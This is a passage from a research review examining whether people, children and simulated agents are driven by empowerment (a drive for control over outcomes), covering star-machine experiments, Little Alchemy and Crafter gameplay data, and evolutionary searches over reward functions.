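Yiu and colleagues tried to separate control from variety by asking 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults to choose between three machines. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. A narrator dropped three medium-sized stars into each slot, and another star came out each time. The constant machine always produced the same size, which was large for some participants and medium for others. The matching machine produced a star the same size as the slot. The random machine produced all three sizes with no pattern. All 27 results stayed on the screen so that participants didn't have to remember them.

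Only the matching machine lets its user control the star's size by choosing a slot, so it gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of empowerment over size. The other two machines give 0 bits. The constant machine's slots all do the same thing, so its user can decide only whether to put a star in, although Yiu and colleagues call it "purely controllable". When it turned medium stars into medium stars, even that decision did not affect the size.

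The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star, which no machine had yet made. They also asked participants to make hats of three sizes and light bulbs of different brightnesses. Participants had to work out that a slot for large stars would also make large hats and bright bulbs.

| Task in Study 1 | Children correct | Adults correct | Expected by chance |
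|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small star | 46% | 81% | 33% |
| Hats of three sizes | 56% | 87% | 22% on average |
| Bright bulb, if the constant machine made large stars | 72% | 77% | 42% |
| Bright bulb, if it made medium stars | 58% | 70% | 8% |
| Dim bulb | 48% | 69% | 17% |

Children did better than chance on every task, and they chose the matching machine most often. More than half of them got the hardest task, the extra small star, wrong. Depending on the task, they chose the random machine between a fifth and a quarter of the time. This machine could produce every size of hat, but not on demand. Adults chose it much less often.

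In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults tried two machines. On the size machine, the slot a star went into determined its size, while its brightness varied at random. On the hue machine, the slot determined brightness and size varied at random. Participants dropped in 18 stars themselves. When asked for an extra large star, 46% of the children and 63% of the adults chose the correct slot out of eight. For an extra bright star, 42% of the children and 70% of the adults did. When asked which machine they would keep to "make bigger things", about 73% of children chose the size machine, and 71% chose the hue machine to "make brighter things".

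So children can ignore a conspicuous change that they don't control and find the one they do. Seeking empowerment would be difficult without this ability. But these tasks can't show that children want control, because in each one an adult told them what to make. A child who cared only about pleasing the adult would also use the matching machine to make a small hat. In the second study, the two machines gave the same empowerment, 1.58 bits each, so a child who wanted only influence would have had no preference between them. The children's preference changed with the goal the adult gave them, as we would expect if they were choosing the machine that suited the task.

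### Work and play

The best test of a drive came at the end of the first study, when the researchers asked participants which machine they would keep if they had to "work to make new things", and which they would keep if they were just getting more things to play with.

| Machine chosen in Study 1 | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
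| Constant | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Random | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

The paper reports that 66.7% of adults chose the random machine for work, but this must be a misprint for 6.67%, because 75% chose the matching machine. The test statistics confirm this, as they correspond to 90, 22 and 8 of the 120 adults.

When they chose a machine for play, the children showed no preference. By the same kind of calculation, 25 chose the matching machine, 27 the constant one and 28 the random one. They favoured the matching machine only when the question mentioned work. This fits poorly with Gopnik's thesis, since she considers play the natural place to see children seeking empowerment, and the choice for play was the only one that came without a task. If a drive for influence governed their play, the children should have clearly favoured the matching machine for it.

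One explanation for the even split is that many children were guessing. Yiu and colleagues suggest another possibility when discussing children's use of the random machine in the earlier tasks: children may be especially sensitive to information gain. A child who has understood the matching machine has little more to learn from it, whereas the random one might still turn out to have a hidden pattern. White's view that pleasure in effects fades with familiarity would lead to a similar prediction. Some children may also have thought less about operating the machine than about the toys they would get from it, and so enjoyed being surprised. Since each child made only one choice for play, the even split could also conceal strong but opposite preferences.

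Adults are better evidence for a taste for control, because 59% of them chose the matching machine even for play. However, they had just completed a dozen tasks in which they usually needed that machine. They may have learned to like it because it had been useful, as the mouse came to value the blue door that led to sugar.

A more direct test would leave children alone with the machines and record which one they kept using. The random machine could replay, in a jumbled order, the stars another child had made on the matching machine, so that both offered the same variety. If children want control, they should keep using the matching machine after they understand it, without anyone asking them to make anything.

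### Which motives go with learning

Even if children do not always prefer control, seeking it might help people learn about causes. *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Dai and Gopnik, 2025) compared empowerment with information gain and entropy in two experiments, each with about 40 adults.

In the first experiment, participants spent up to ten minutes combining coloured objects in a virtual pot to discover a hidden rule for which pairs produced a new object. Empowerment predicted their choices best, though information gain and entropy also helped. Participants then answered 12 questions about new combinations. Those whose choices had scored higher on empowerment answered more accurately, and an increase of one standard deviation in that score multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4. Neither information gain nor entropy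 predicted accuracy.

In the second experiment, participants built objects from three features, such as colour and shape, to find out which features set off a detector. The detector went off 80% of the time for the right combination and 20% otherwise. This time, empowerment and information gain both predicted who identified the right features, with odds ratios of 2.1 and 1.7, but entropy again did not.

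The experiments may differ because of how the researchers measured information gain. In the first, they used a formula that rewards trying combinations one has seldom tried, which is closer to measuring novelty. In the second, they calculated how much each test would reduce uncertainty about the rule. Empowerment alone therefore did better only when information gain was roughly approximated. Both results are also correlations. Someone who already half understands the rule can choose combinations that work, so understanding may have been as much a cause of control as a result of it.

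Dai and Gopnik also acknowledge that their experiments do not show what people would have explored for its own sake, because participants were told to discover the rule and earned a bonus for good performance.

### What a program learns from seeking control

Researchers can give a program a drive for empowerment and then examine what it has learned. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach studied programs that learn by the guessing-model method, but with a model that guesses whole skills instead of single actions. The guessing model needs an internal description of each situation to work out which skill the program used.

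Bastankhah and colleagues divide a situation into three parts. The program can change the first, such as its own position. It cannot change the second, but that part affects what its actions do, as wind affects a thrown ball. The third part, like the colour of the walls in a maze, cannot be changed and has no effect on what the program's actions do. They prove that a program can maximise empowerment while ignoring the third part, because reacting to it never makes more outcomes possible. Other equally good solutions might still depend on the third part, so to prove that the program's description leaves it out, they must also assume that the program uses as little information as it can.

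The programs ignored irrelevant features without any special encouragement. The researchers added random numbers or pixels to the programs' observations of a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen. The learned descriptions were roughly a thousand or more times as sensitive to relevant features as to this noise. Agents later trained to earn ordinary rewards did much better when they used these descriptions than when they used the raw, noisy observations.

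This supports part of Gopnik's claim that seeking empowerment leads to a causal model. But the model is about control and is not a complete account of what causes what. The proof that it includes every relevant feature assumes a predictable world in which, for any two situations, there is some starting point from which the program could reach either in a set number of steps. Without conditions like these, the model can miss relevant features. Bastankhah and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the model is enough to recover the full causal structure of even the relevant features. It can also leave out real causes that the program has no use for. A program that never went near the sea would have no reason to represent the moon, the tides or the connection between them.

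### Empowerment over one's own ideas

Ji and colleagues point out that maximising empowerment depends heavily on how the agent represents the world. Someone has to decide what the agent should represent, and the original formula leaves out the gain from understanding the world better, which Gopnik cares about most. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) proposed also measuring an agent's control over its own knowledge. They imagine a player of the building game Minecraft who has put all her effort into a wooden fortress designed for one forest. The fortress is useless in a desert, but a player who had learned about materials and building techniques could make something else.

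Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, develop this idea, which they call representational empowerment. In simplified notation, it is

R(z) = max over p(u) of I(U; Z′ | z)

Here z is the agent's current set of ideas, U is a sequence of edits to that set, such as adding or removing a concept, and Z′ is the resulting set. The formula is the same as for ordinary empowerment, with edits in place of actions and ideas in place of the outside world. An agent has high representational empowerment if it can reliably change its ideas into many different ones.

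To test whether people behave this way, the researchers gave 70 participants flasks whose temperature, colour and weight affected one another. Before each test, a participant chose to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer detail distinguished more values but contained more noise. Later, the participant had to set certain properties to target values. People chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and their use of medium rose from 35% to 46% over the four tasks. Representational empowerment predicted the level of detail people chose better than information gain or ordinary empowerment did. Ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask and property they chose to change.

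The researchers scored simulated learners from 0 to 1 on how well they recovered the true causal links in new tasks. Learners that chose at random scored 0.37. Those that used ordinary empowerment to choose both the level of detail and what to change scored only 0.12. They always preferred fine detail, because they treated more possible values as more outcomes to control, however noisy the measurements were. Learners that used representational empowerment to choose the level of detail and ordinary empowerment to choose what to change scored 0.70. When they kept representational empowerment for the level of detail but used information gain to choose what to change, they scored 0.60.

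These simulations are evidence against the simple claim that gaining empowerment makes an agent's causal model more accurate. Ordinary empowerment was very useful for choosing experiments, but only after something else had chosen a sensible way to describe the results.

In the final experiment, a language model invented concepts for solving small grid-world games, and a program decided which to keep. The program kept general concepts, such as getting a key before going on, and dropped those that worked only at a particular position. The system succeeded on 47% of new tasks in one set of games and 48% in another. When the program instead kept every concept that worked reliably, the system succeeded on only 3% and 6%.

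The program could not calculate representational empowerment exactly, so it used an approximation:

V = q × Σ [P(goal | with the concept) − P(goal | without it)] − cost

Here q is the probability that the concept is valid, and the sum adds up how much the concept improves the chance of reaching each of a set of sample goals. But a reward-seeking agent would value a concept in the same way if it earned one point per goal and didn't know which goals it would face. The flask experiment can be read similarly, since the participants knew they would have to reach goals, and medium detail helped them do it.

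## Players who explore a game without instructions

The children who chose between star machines, and most of the adults in the related experiments, were pursuing a goal someone else had given them. Some video games have no stated objective or visible score, so players must decide for themselves what is worth doing. The computer records every move, so researchers can check whether players make the choices an agent seeking empowerment would make. To some extent they do, but other motives would lead to nearly the same choices.

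### Little Alchemy

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed three weeks of play in Little Alchemy 2. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air, combines objects two at a time, and keeps every new object. Fire and earth make lava, lava and sea make primordial soup, and later combinations can produce a human. The game contains 720 objects, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs, or about 1.3%, produce anything.

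The data cover 29,493 unpaid players and 4,691,033 attempted combinations. On average, players tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 objects. Nine players found all 720 objects.

Brändle and colleagues defined an object's empowerment as the number of different objects it can help to make. A human can help to make 83 others, including a hacker, a ninja and love, whereas an alien can help to make only a UFO. Combining life with clay, which makes a human, is therefore far more empowering than combining life with space, which makes an alien. This measure is simpler than channel capacity. It counts what an object could add, not everything the player can do at that moment, and it includes combinations with objects the player may not have found yet.

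Players do not know the recipes, so the researchers also had to estimate what players could guess. They trained neural networks on part of the game to predict, from two objects' names, whether the objects would combine and what they would make. Then they compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the same player could have chosen.

One rival to empowerment was a preference for objects the player had seldom used. The researchers gave each object an uncertainty bonus:

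U = √( log T / (t + 1) )

T is the number of combinations the player has tried so far, and t is how many of them included that object. An object the player has used three times gets half the bonus of one she has never used.

A mixture of empowerment and uncertainty described players' choices best, with a weight of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. The uncertainty result is shaky because the researchers' checks could not fully distinguish players who followed the uncertainty bonus from players who chose at random. Players also strongly tended to reuse objects they had just used. The screen layout encourages this, since objects from a failed attempt stay in the play area, but the tendency also appeared in a version without a play area. Empowerment still predicted choices after the researchers accounted for this tendency.

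### A wish for more discoveries

A more serious rival explanation is that players want the next combination to work. A pair that fails gives the player nothing new to combine, so a player who wants successes will often choose the same pairs as one who wants empowerment. To separate the two, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other pairs that would have succeeded, and failures only with other failures. Players still favoured the more empowering objects, but the weight was only 0.08. In another analysis that included the predicted chance of success as a separate factor, it was 0.12. These weights come from different versions of the empowerment model and are not strictly comparable with 0.38. Still, much of the original effect may have been a preference for combinations that work.

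Neither test rules out a player who wants to make as many discoveries as possible over the whole game. Suppose that each new object is worth 1 point to her, that her discount factor is 0.9, like the mouse's, and that every attempt works. If nothing else is left to make, the alien is worth 1 point plus 0.9 for the UFO, or 1.9. The human is worth 1 point plus a discounted point for each of 83 more objects, or almost 10 in total. She will therefore make the human, even though she doesn't value options for their own sake.

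In Brändle and colleagues' simulations, a program that knew the true recipes and chose by empowerment filled its inventory faster than people did, while a program that followed the uncertainty bonus did slightly better than chance. So a reward-first theorist can say that players seek versatile objects in order to find many objects.

The point at which people stopped playing also fits both accounts. Players were more likely to continue if they had recently made empowering objects, and less likely if their recent combinations had merely worked. The researchers suggest that people like to "end on a high", stopping soon after a success that leads to nothing further. When many more discoveries are within reach, a player has good reason to continue, whether they want discoveries or options.

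In a follow-up, the researchers recruited 97 people to play a smaller version, Tiny Alchemy, and 98 to play Tiny Pixels. The two games had the same recipes, but Tiny Pixels replaced the pictures with scrambled pixels and the names with nonsense words such as "Vode" and "Phrime". Players of Tiny Alchemy favoured empowering objects, with a weight of 0.30. In Tiny Pixels the weight was slightly below zero, and players found 28 objects on average, compared with 89 in Tiny Alchemy.

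So people need to know something about the world before they can choose what will empower them. Byrnes raises a similar objection about newborns, who are in a similar position to someone deciding what to do with a Phrime. But the result doesn't show what motivates players, because a player who wants to make discoveries also can't plan for them without knowing what the objects are.

In the follow-up, participants playing Tiny Alchemy earned ten cents for every object they discovered, so they had an external reason to seek versatile objects. They behaved much like the unpaid players of the original game. Brändle and colleagues take this similarity as reassurance that the smaller game is a faithful version of the original. It also shows that the pattern they attribute to a drive for empowerment can appear in people who are paid for discoveries.

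### Crafter

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared people with trained agents in Crafter, the survival game that Ji and colleagues used. They analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who played for up to 20 minutes after a short video about the controller. Nobody told them what to aim for. A player can collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe from it and use the pickaxe to mine coal. The researchers measured progress mainly by how many of these and other achievements a player reached, from a list the players never saw. Some achievements, such as drinking, help the player survive, but making tools does not, so players who made tools must have had another reason.

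The researchers estimated empowerment from each player's own record. They defined a situation by what the player was facing, what she was carrying, and whether her health, food, water or energy had just improved. For every action in every situation, they counted what happened next and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out movement, calculated the channel capacity of each situation, and added up the results.

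For example, if a player with an empty inventory tries every action in front of a tree, one action gives her wood and the others change nothing, so she has two outcomes, or 1 bit. Later, at a crafting table with enough wood, she finds she can make a pickaxe, make a sword or do nothing. Those three outcomes add 1.58 bits, bringing her total to 2.58. A table she had never tried would have added nothing, however many tools she could have made there. Lidayan and colleagues call this total "experienced empowerment". It measures the influence a player has discovered so far, not how much she has at any one moment.

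When each action has been tried only a few times, luck can look like control. Someone who tried each of the random dial's ten settings once would probably see six or seven different numbers. Taken at face value, those results imply about 2.7 bits of influence, but the true figure is 0. The problem is smaller for actions with reliable effects, such as making a sword.

Adults who reached more achievements also had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. In children, overall achievement was associated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with almost the same title, had found no consistent link between information gain and progress. Both studies used the same participants and the same formula for information gain, so the result seems to depend on details of the analysis. The formula is also a crude measure of learning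 because it depends only on how often a player has tried an action in a given situation, so a player's first press of a button that does nothing counts as much as discovering how to make a pickaxe.

The measures also followed different courses over a session. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide exploration early on, and control later. But the same curves could come from a player whose motives never change. Imagine that she discovers ten new situations a minute, has 1 bit of influence in each, and visits them all equally often:

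| Minutes played | Entropy (bits) | Total empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 200 |

Halfway through, the player's entropy has reached 87% of its final value and her empowerment has reached 50%. Entropy is a logarithm, so it grows by one bit each time the number of situations doubles, while the empowerment total grows with every situation she learns to influence. The agents' curves had the same shapes, although none of them was rewarded for empowerment.

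### Agents with known rewards

Lidayan and colleagues trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. The first kind had a reward based on entropy, and the second had one based on information gain. The third had a reward tailored to the game, which gave agents a point whenever they reached an achievement for the first time in a life, and added or subtracted a tenth of a point as their health rose or fell.

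The agents with the tailored reward did better than the other agents on most measures of progress, and matched adults on the average share of achievements per life. Adults beat the entropy and information-gain agents on every measure within a few thousand actions, though they already knew about axes and trees from outside the game.

This result gives little support to the reward-first account, because the researchers had rewarded those agents for almost exactly what they then measured. They included the agents to confirm that the training worked. They did not train an agent to seek empowerment, because calculating it would have taken too much computing power, so the study does not compare the two motives. The tailored reward is also similar to a reward for influence. The achievements cover the meaningful changes a player can make in Crafter, so an agent that earns a point for each is being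 rewarded for having effects, though a designer chose which effects count.

The agents' empowerment scores are more informative, because researchers know that these agents were not trained to seek empowerment. The information-gain agents scored higher on empowerment than the children. In the preprint, the agents with the tailored reward also scored higher than the children, and about as high as the information-gain agents. *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, an early version of the study by Du and colleagues, found that all three measures correlated with success in intrinsically motivated agents as well as in people.

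Empowerment and progress would be correlated for almost any goal a player had. For example, making a pickaxe is an achievement, and it also raises the player's empowerment total by putting her in new situations where her actions have new effects. The published paper's evidence therefore does not fully support its remark that human performance "appeared to be driven by empowerment".

### Whether novelty comes before control

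Simulations give a better reason to expect novelty to matter first than the Crafter curves do. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) placed agents in a grid world with walls, slippery ice and lava. An agent that sought only information gain explored the most, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. An agent that sought only empowerment never left its starting position.

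The empowerment agent was cautious because it estimated its influence from what it had learned so far, and an action with an unknown result seems to offer no control. It therefore placed no value on unfamiliar squares, even if they would have given it more influence. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the map and died less often for each new square it found.

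A further test used agents that learned their own model of the world from images. An agent rewarded only for empowerment explored its starting room but still didn't get through the narrow exit. When obstacles moved at random, though, it kept roaming to maintain its influence, while the information-gain agent fixated on the moving walls.

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards, including empowerment, across a range of simulated environments. The best reward depended heavily on the environment, but agents that combined novelty with information gain always came close to the best possible performance. So an explorer may not need a reward for empowerment unless the world is dangerous or changes unpredictably.

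This supports Cannell's suggestion that an intelligent agent seeks surprise first and control later, at least as advice for designing one, but it doesn't show whether people do the same. Brändle and colleagues' method could help test that, because it looks at which of the available options a player picks rather than how her totals grow. If novelty comes first, the weight of uncertainty in a player's choices should fall as she plays, and the weight of empowerment should rise. The players would have to be new to the game but familiar with its objects, since otherwise the change might only reflect their learning what the objects can do.

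### Choosing a room before the coin appears

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, asked what kind of control people prefer. Their 71 participants made 132 choices between virtual rooms, each a three-by-three grid of squares. After the choice, a gold coin would appear at random in one of the eight outer squares, and the experimenter would take the best available action to collect it. Rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how reliably each action led to a particular square.

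A game could have two rooms with two actions each. In the reliable room, each action always leads to its own square. In the unreliable room, each action leads to one of its own two squares with equal probability, so four squares are possible. Both rooms give a 25% chance of collecting the coin and have 1 bit of empowerment by the original formula, but people may still prefer one of them.

Modirshanechi and colleagues proposed a measure with an adjustable setting, ℓ, for how much a person cares about certainty. A simple formula that behaves as they describe is

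C = Σ p(s′)^ℓ

where p(s′) is the highest probability with which any one action leads to square s′, and the sum runs over all the squares. With ℓ at 1, both rooms score 2. With ℓ at 0.5, the unreliable room scores 2.83 and the reliable one still scores 2, so the person prefers to have more squares possibly within reach. With ℓ at 2, the unreliable room scores only 1, and the person prefers squares she is certain to reach.

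Their measure best explained the choices of 50 participants. About two-thirds preferred possible access and a third preferred certain access. None had a setting of exactly 1, which would mean ranking rooms by the average number of coins they yield. Another 17 seemed simply to count the available actions. People who reported more control over their lives tended to have lower settings, though the researchers want more data before relying on this.

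Most people, then, did not simply choose the room with the best average return. But there was always a coin to win, so their choices can be explained by attitudes to reward, without a taste for control beyond what it earns. A low setting fits someone who wants at least some chance of getting the coin wherever it appears, and a high setting fits someone who wants a coin she can be sure of. Modirshanechi and colleagues define the sense of control as readiness "to collect rewards that have yet to be announced", which makes control valuable as a means. Their experiment shows how people weigh different kinds of access to a reward. To test whether people value access without a reward, it would need rooms where no coin could ever appear.

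### Goals and the last move

Players may also have their own goals. Brändle and colleagues point out that someone who wants to make a solar cell would take a different path through Little Alchemy from someone who wants chicken soup. In Crafter, children talked to themselves about goals, saying things like "I need meat!". Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often reached more achievements per life (a correlation of 0.80). This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and keen players may simply talk more about what they're doing.

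Newer AI agents also set themselves goals. *MIT Technology Review reports AI agents invented games, drawings when left alone*, an October 2026 news summary, describes copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.7 that researchers left on a simulated island for 30 hours. Some tried to climb to the highest point or throw a block as high as possible, and one invented a version of basketball. The model learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about games, so its behaviour may reflect imitation more than a basic drive.

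To identify the motive, researchers need a situation, such as the last move of a game, in which an object's future uses don't matter to a player who only wants discoveries. Suppose players of Little Alchemy know that they have one move left, and that they can make either an object that would have led to dozens more or one that is a dead end. A player who only wants discoveries will get one either way and should have no preference, but a player who finds empowerment rewarding in itself should still choose the versatile object. The researchers would have to vary which object is the versatile one, because some people prefer certain objects for unrelated reasons.

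Players might also choose the versatile object because such objects have led to discoveries in the past, which would make it a secondary reward. If so, players who play many short games and always know which move is the last should gradually lose the preference on that move, when the object can't lead to another. If the preference persists, it will be hard to explain as a learned wish for discoveries.

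## Simulated creatures whose rewards are selected for fitness

Researchers can't rerun natural selection to find out which drives it would favour, but they can try something similar with simulated creatures. They can give an agent a drive for empowerment and watch what it does, or try thousands of rewards and keep the ones that produce the most successful learner.

### Why selection might favour a general drive

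Klyubin and colleagues set out the evolutionary argument for empowerment in 2005, starting from how little feedback natural selection gives. A single wrong action can kill an animal, but selection works only through births and deaths, often in a small population, so a species can't evolve the right response to every situation. Klyubin and colleagues therefore proposed that animals have a stand-in for fitness that immediately reflects whether their situation is improving. The stand-in should depend only on what the animal can sense and do, and it should still work if the species' body or surroundings change.

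They thought the number of options open to an animal could be that stand-in, because sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. They also mention the board game Othello, in which strategy improved greatly once players realised they should usually prefer positions with more available moves. Othello also shows the limits of the idea. The player with the most discs at the end wins, so having many moves is only a means to winning and doesn't help on the last turn.

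The argument's first step is that selection favours stand-ins for reproduction. This is plausible, and Byrnes could agree, since hunger and fear of heights are both stand-ins. The second step, that one of these stand-ins is general, is less clear. Salge and colleagues suggest that a general drive might have evolved to solve one problem and then survived because it helped with others.

The "behavioural empowerment hypothesis" is that animals have evolved to act as though they wanted as much empowerment as possible whenever they have no specific goal. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die, which leaves them with no options, but they are not a counterexample because spawning is a specific goal. A defender could excuse any failure in the same way, so researchers have to say in advance when an animal has no specific goal. A well-fed toddler at play seems a good candidate, and toddlers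 don't stay in the middle of the room, as the hypothesis seems to predict they would.

Klyubin and colleagues also simulated a kind of evolution. An agent on a grid could sense a signal from a central source, and over 1,000 generations the program kept the sensors that gave the agent the most empowerment, after a small penalty for complexity. Near the source, the best sensors showed the agent roughly where it was. Farther away, they showed only the direction of the source. These are sensible adaptations, but the researchers selected for empowerment directly. Salge and colleagues suggest evolving agents for another objective and measuring whether their empowerment also increases along the way.

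Selection for empowerment and selection for fitness can have different results. Both would tend to remove the eyes of a fish that lives in total darkness, if having eyes put it at any disadvantage. But if the fish could produce a flash that only it could see, selection for empowerment would preserve the eyes and the flash, even if the flash were useless, because the fish would have an effect it could perceive. Selection for fitness would remove a useless flash and the eyes if they used up energy.

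### What agents driven only by empowerment do

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment across a maze of 100 squares. In five steps, an agent can reach 11 squares from the most cramped position and 46 from the most open, so its five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. An agent that moves towards higher empowerment leaves dead ends for more central places. Squares with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have short routes to the rest of the maze, including parts more than ten steps away.

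In an open field with no box, the agent can reach 61 squares in five steps from anywhere, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. A box that won't move blocks some of those squares and lowers empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, empowerment nearby rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now reach some 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If it can push the box but not see it, the box doesn't change its empowerment. So an agent that seeks empowerment will approach a box it can both push and see, without being told that boxes matter.

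Salge and colleagues describe a similar result with a pendulum. At each moment, a program compared five ways of driving the motor and chose the one predicted to lead to the most empowerment. It swung the pendulum up and balanced it upright, which is the goal most people would have set. But with a stronger motor, the pendulum can end up hanging at the bottom, apparently because the motor is powerful enough to move it to any position from there. The balancing therefore depended on the motor being weak as well as on the drive for empowerment.

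Other simulations produced behaviour that looks social or protective. In one, researchers evolved groups of agents that could sense only how many others were around them. An isolated agent had nothing to perceive and a crowded one could not move, so the agents settled into patterns between isolation and crowding. In the 2014 paper by Salge and colleagues, agents with different bodies built different surroundings in a world of blocks and acted to survive hazards. An empowerment-seeking agent can avoid death without a separate fear of it, because all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect, which makes its empowerment 0 bits.

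So one quantity can produce what look like separate drives for open space, company and safety. That makes the empowerment-first account possible, but it doesn't show that animals work this way, since an agent with several specific drives could behave very similarly.

### Where an empowerment drive fails

The behaviour depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it looks only one step ahead, it has as much empowerment in the middle of a locked three-by-three cell as in an open field. If it looks five steps ahead, it has no reason to approach a box or avoid a cliff that is ten steps away.

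Looking much further ahead causes the opposite problem. In the 100-square maze, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach any square from any other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and it has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the all-powerful gods who had to take part in the Trojan War through limited human fighters.

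An agent that can sense its own actions has the same difficulty. If it keeps a record of its last five moves, every sequence of five moves leads to a different observation, even when the agent spends all five walking into walls. With five actions to choose from, there are 3,125 sequences, so its empowerment is 11.6 bits wherever it stands.

Animals are in a similar position, because they feel their limbs move and remember what they have just done. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left hand feels different from turning it with the right. A drive that valued this difference as much as the difference between eating and going hungry would be little help to an animal. Something has to determine which sensations count. Ji and colleagues did this for their Crafter agents by measuring only the inventory.

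An agent that looks many steps ahead also has too many action sequences to check, so in 2014 Salge and colleagues tried a random sample instead. This works well if random behaviour leads to every outcome about equally often, but it can miss rare outcomes. Suppose 91% of sequences lead to one outcome and 1% lead to each of nine others. By their formula, an agent that tries 100 sequences will find 6.7 of the ten outcomes on average and estimate its empowerment at about 2.7 bits instead of 3.3. An agent that tries only ten sequences will find fewer than two outcomes on average. An animal using this shortcut would tend to overlook unusual opportunities, such as the one way out of a trap.

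### A search through 54,000 reward functions

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, did not start from any particular drive. They decided what would count as evolutionary success and searched for the reward function that led to the most of it:

r* = arg max over r of E[ F(h) ]

Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the life history of an agent that learns from it, and F is the fitness of that life. E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into and the chance events in each. "Arg max" selects the r with the highest average fitness. The agent itself learns only from r, not from F.

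The obvious reward function gives reward only for events that add to fitness. If it always worked best, selection would not favour making play or exploration rewarding.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box held food. After opening it, the agent had one step to eat the food before it escaped. At each step, an open box had a 10% chance of closing and refilling with food. Each meal added 1 to fitness and satisfied the agent for one step. The boxes were in different corners in different lives but never moved within a life.

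Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number from −1 to 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version of the experiment, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first half. For each version, the table gives the best reward function overall and the best one that rewarded only eating.

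| Agent's situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: eating only | Food late: best | Food late: eating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
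| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both versions, the best reward function led to more meals than the best one that rewarded only eating. The best function overall made opening a box rewarding, although opening adds nothing to fitness. When food came late, the agent still lost 0.01 points when it opened a box, but it lost 0.05 at other times when it was hungry, so it learned to open boxes. It practised on empty boxes for the first half of its life and already knew the way to them when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating lost 0.01 points at every step of that first half, whatever it did.

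The best reward functions also gave more reward for a meal when the other box was open, although every meal added the same amount to fitness. This encouraged the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box took ten steps to close on average, and the trip to the other box usually took fewer, so running was better than waiting. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly loitered beside one box until it closed. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not stop to eat.

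### Foragers that needed curiosity

In the second experiment, the agent lived on a three-by-three grid made up of three dead-end corridors. There was a worm at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two, chosen at random. The agent could not see a worm until it reached it. It learned a model of the world and planned with it, but its plans took no account of which corridors it had just checked. The candidate reward functions had two parts:

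r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation, so the second part rewards it for doing things it hasn't done recently. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much each part matters. Singh and colleagues averaged the results over 200 simulated lives of 10,000 steps each.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten |
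|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Agents that wandered at random did far better than agents rewarded only for eating. The latter had faulty models that led them to expect food where they had found it before, so they got stuck instead of searching. The best reward function gave 0.89 points for an action the agent had not taken for ten steps, about six times as much as for a meal. Agents with this reward function had the same faulty models, but they ate a worm about every 24 steps.

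Rewards like these make up for the learner's limitations. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best to want only descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it also wants things that usually lead to descendants. In the worm experiment, an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked could have searched well even if rewarded only for food.

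### Whether selection produced a drive for influence

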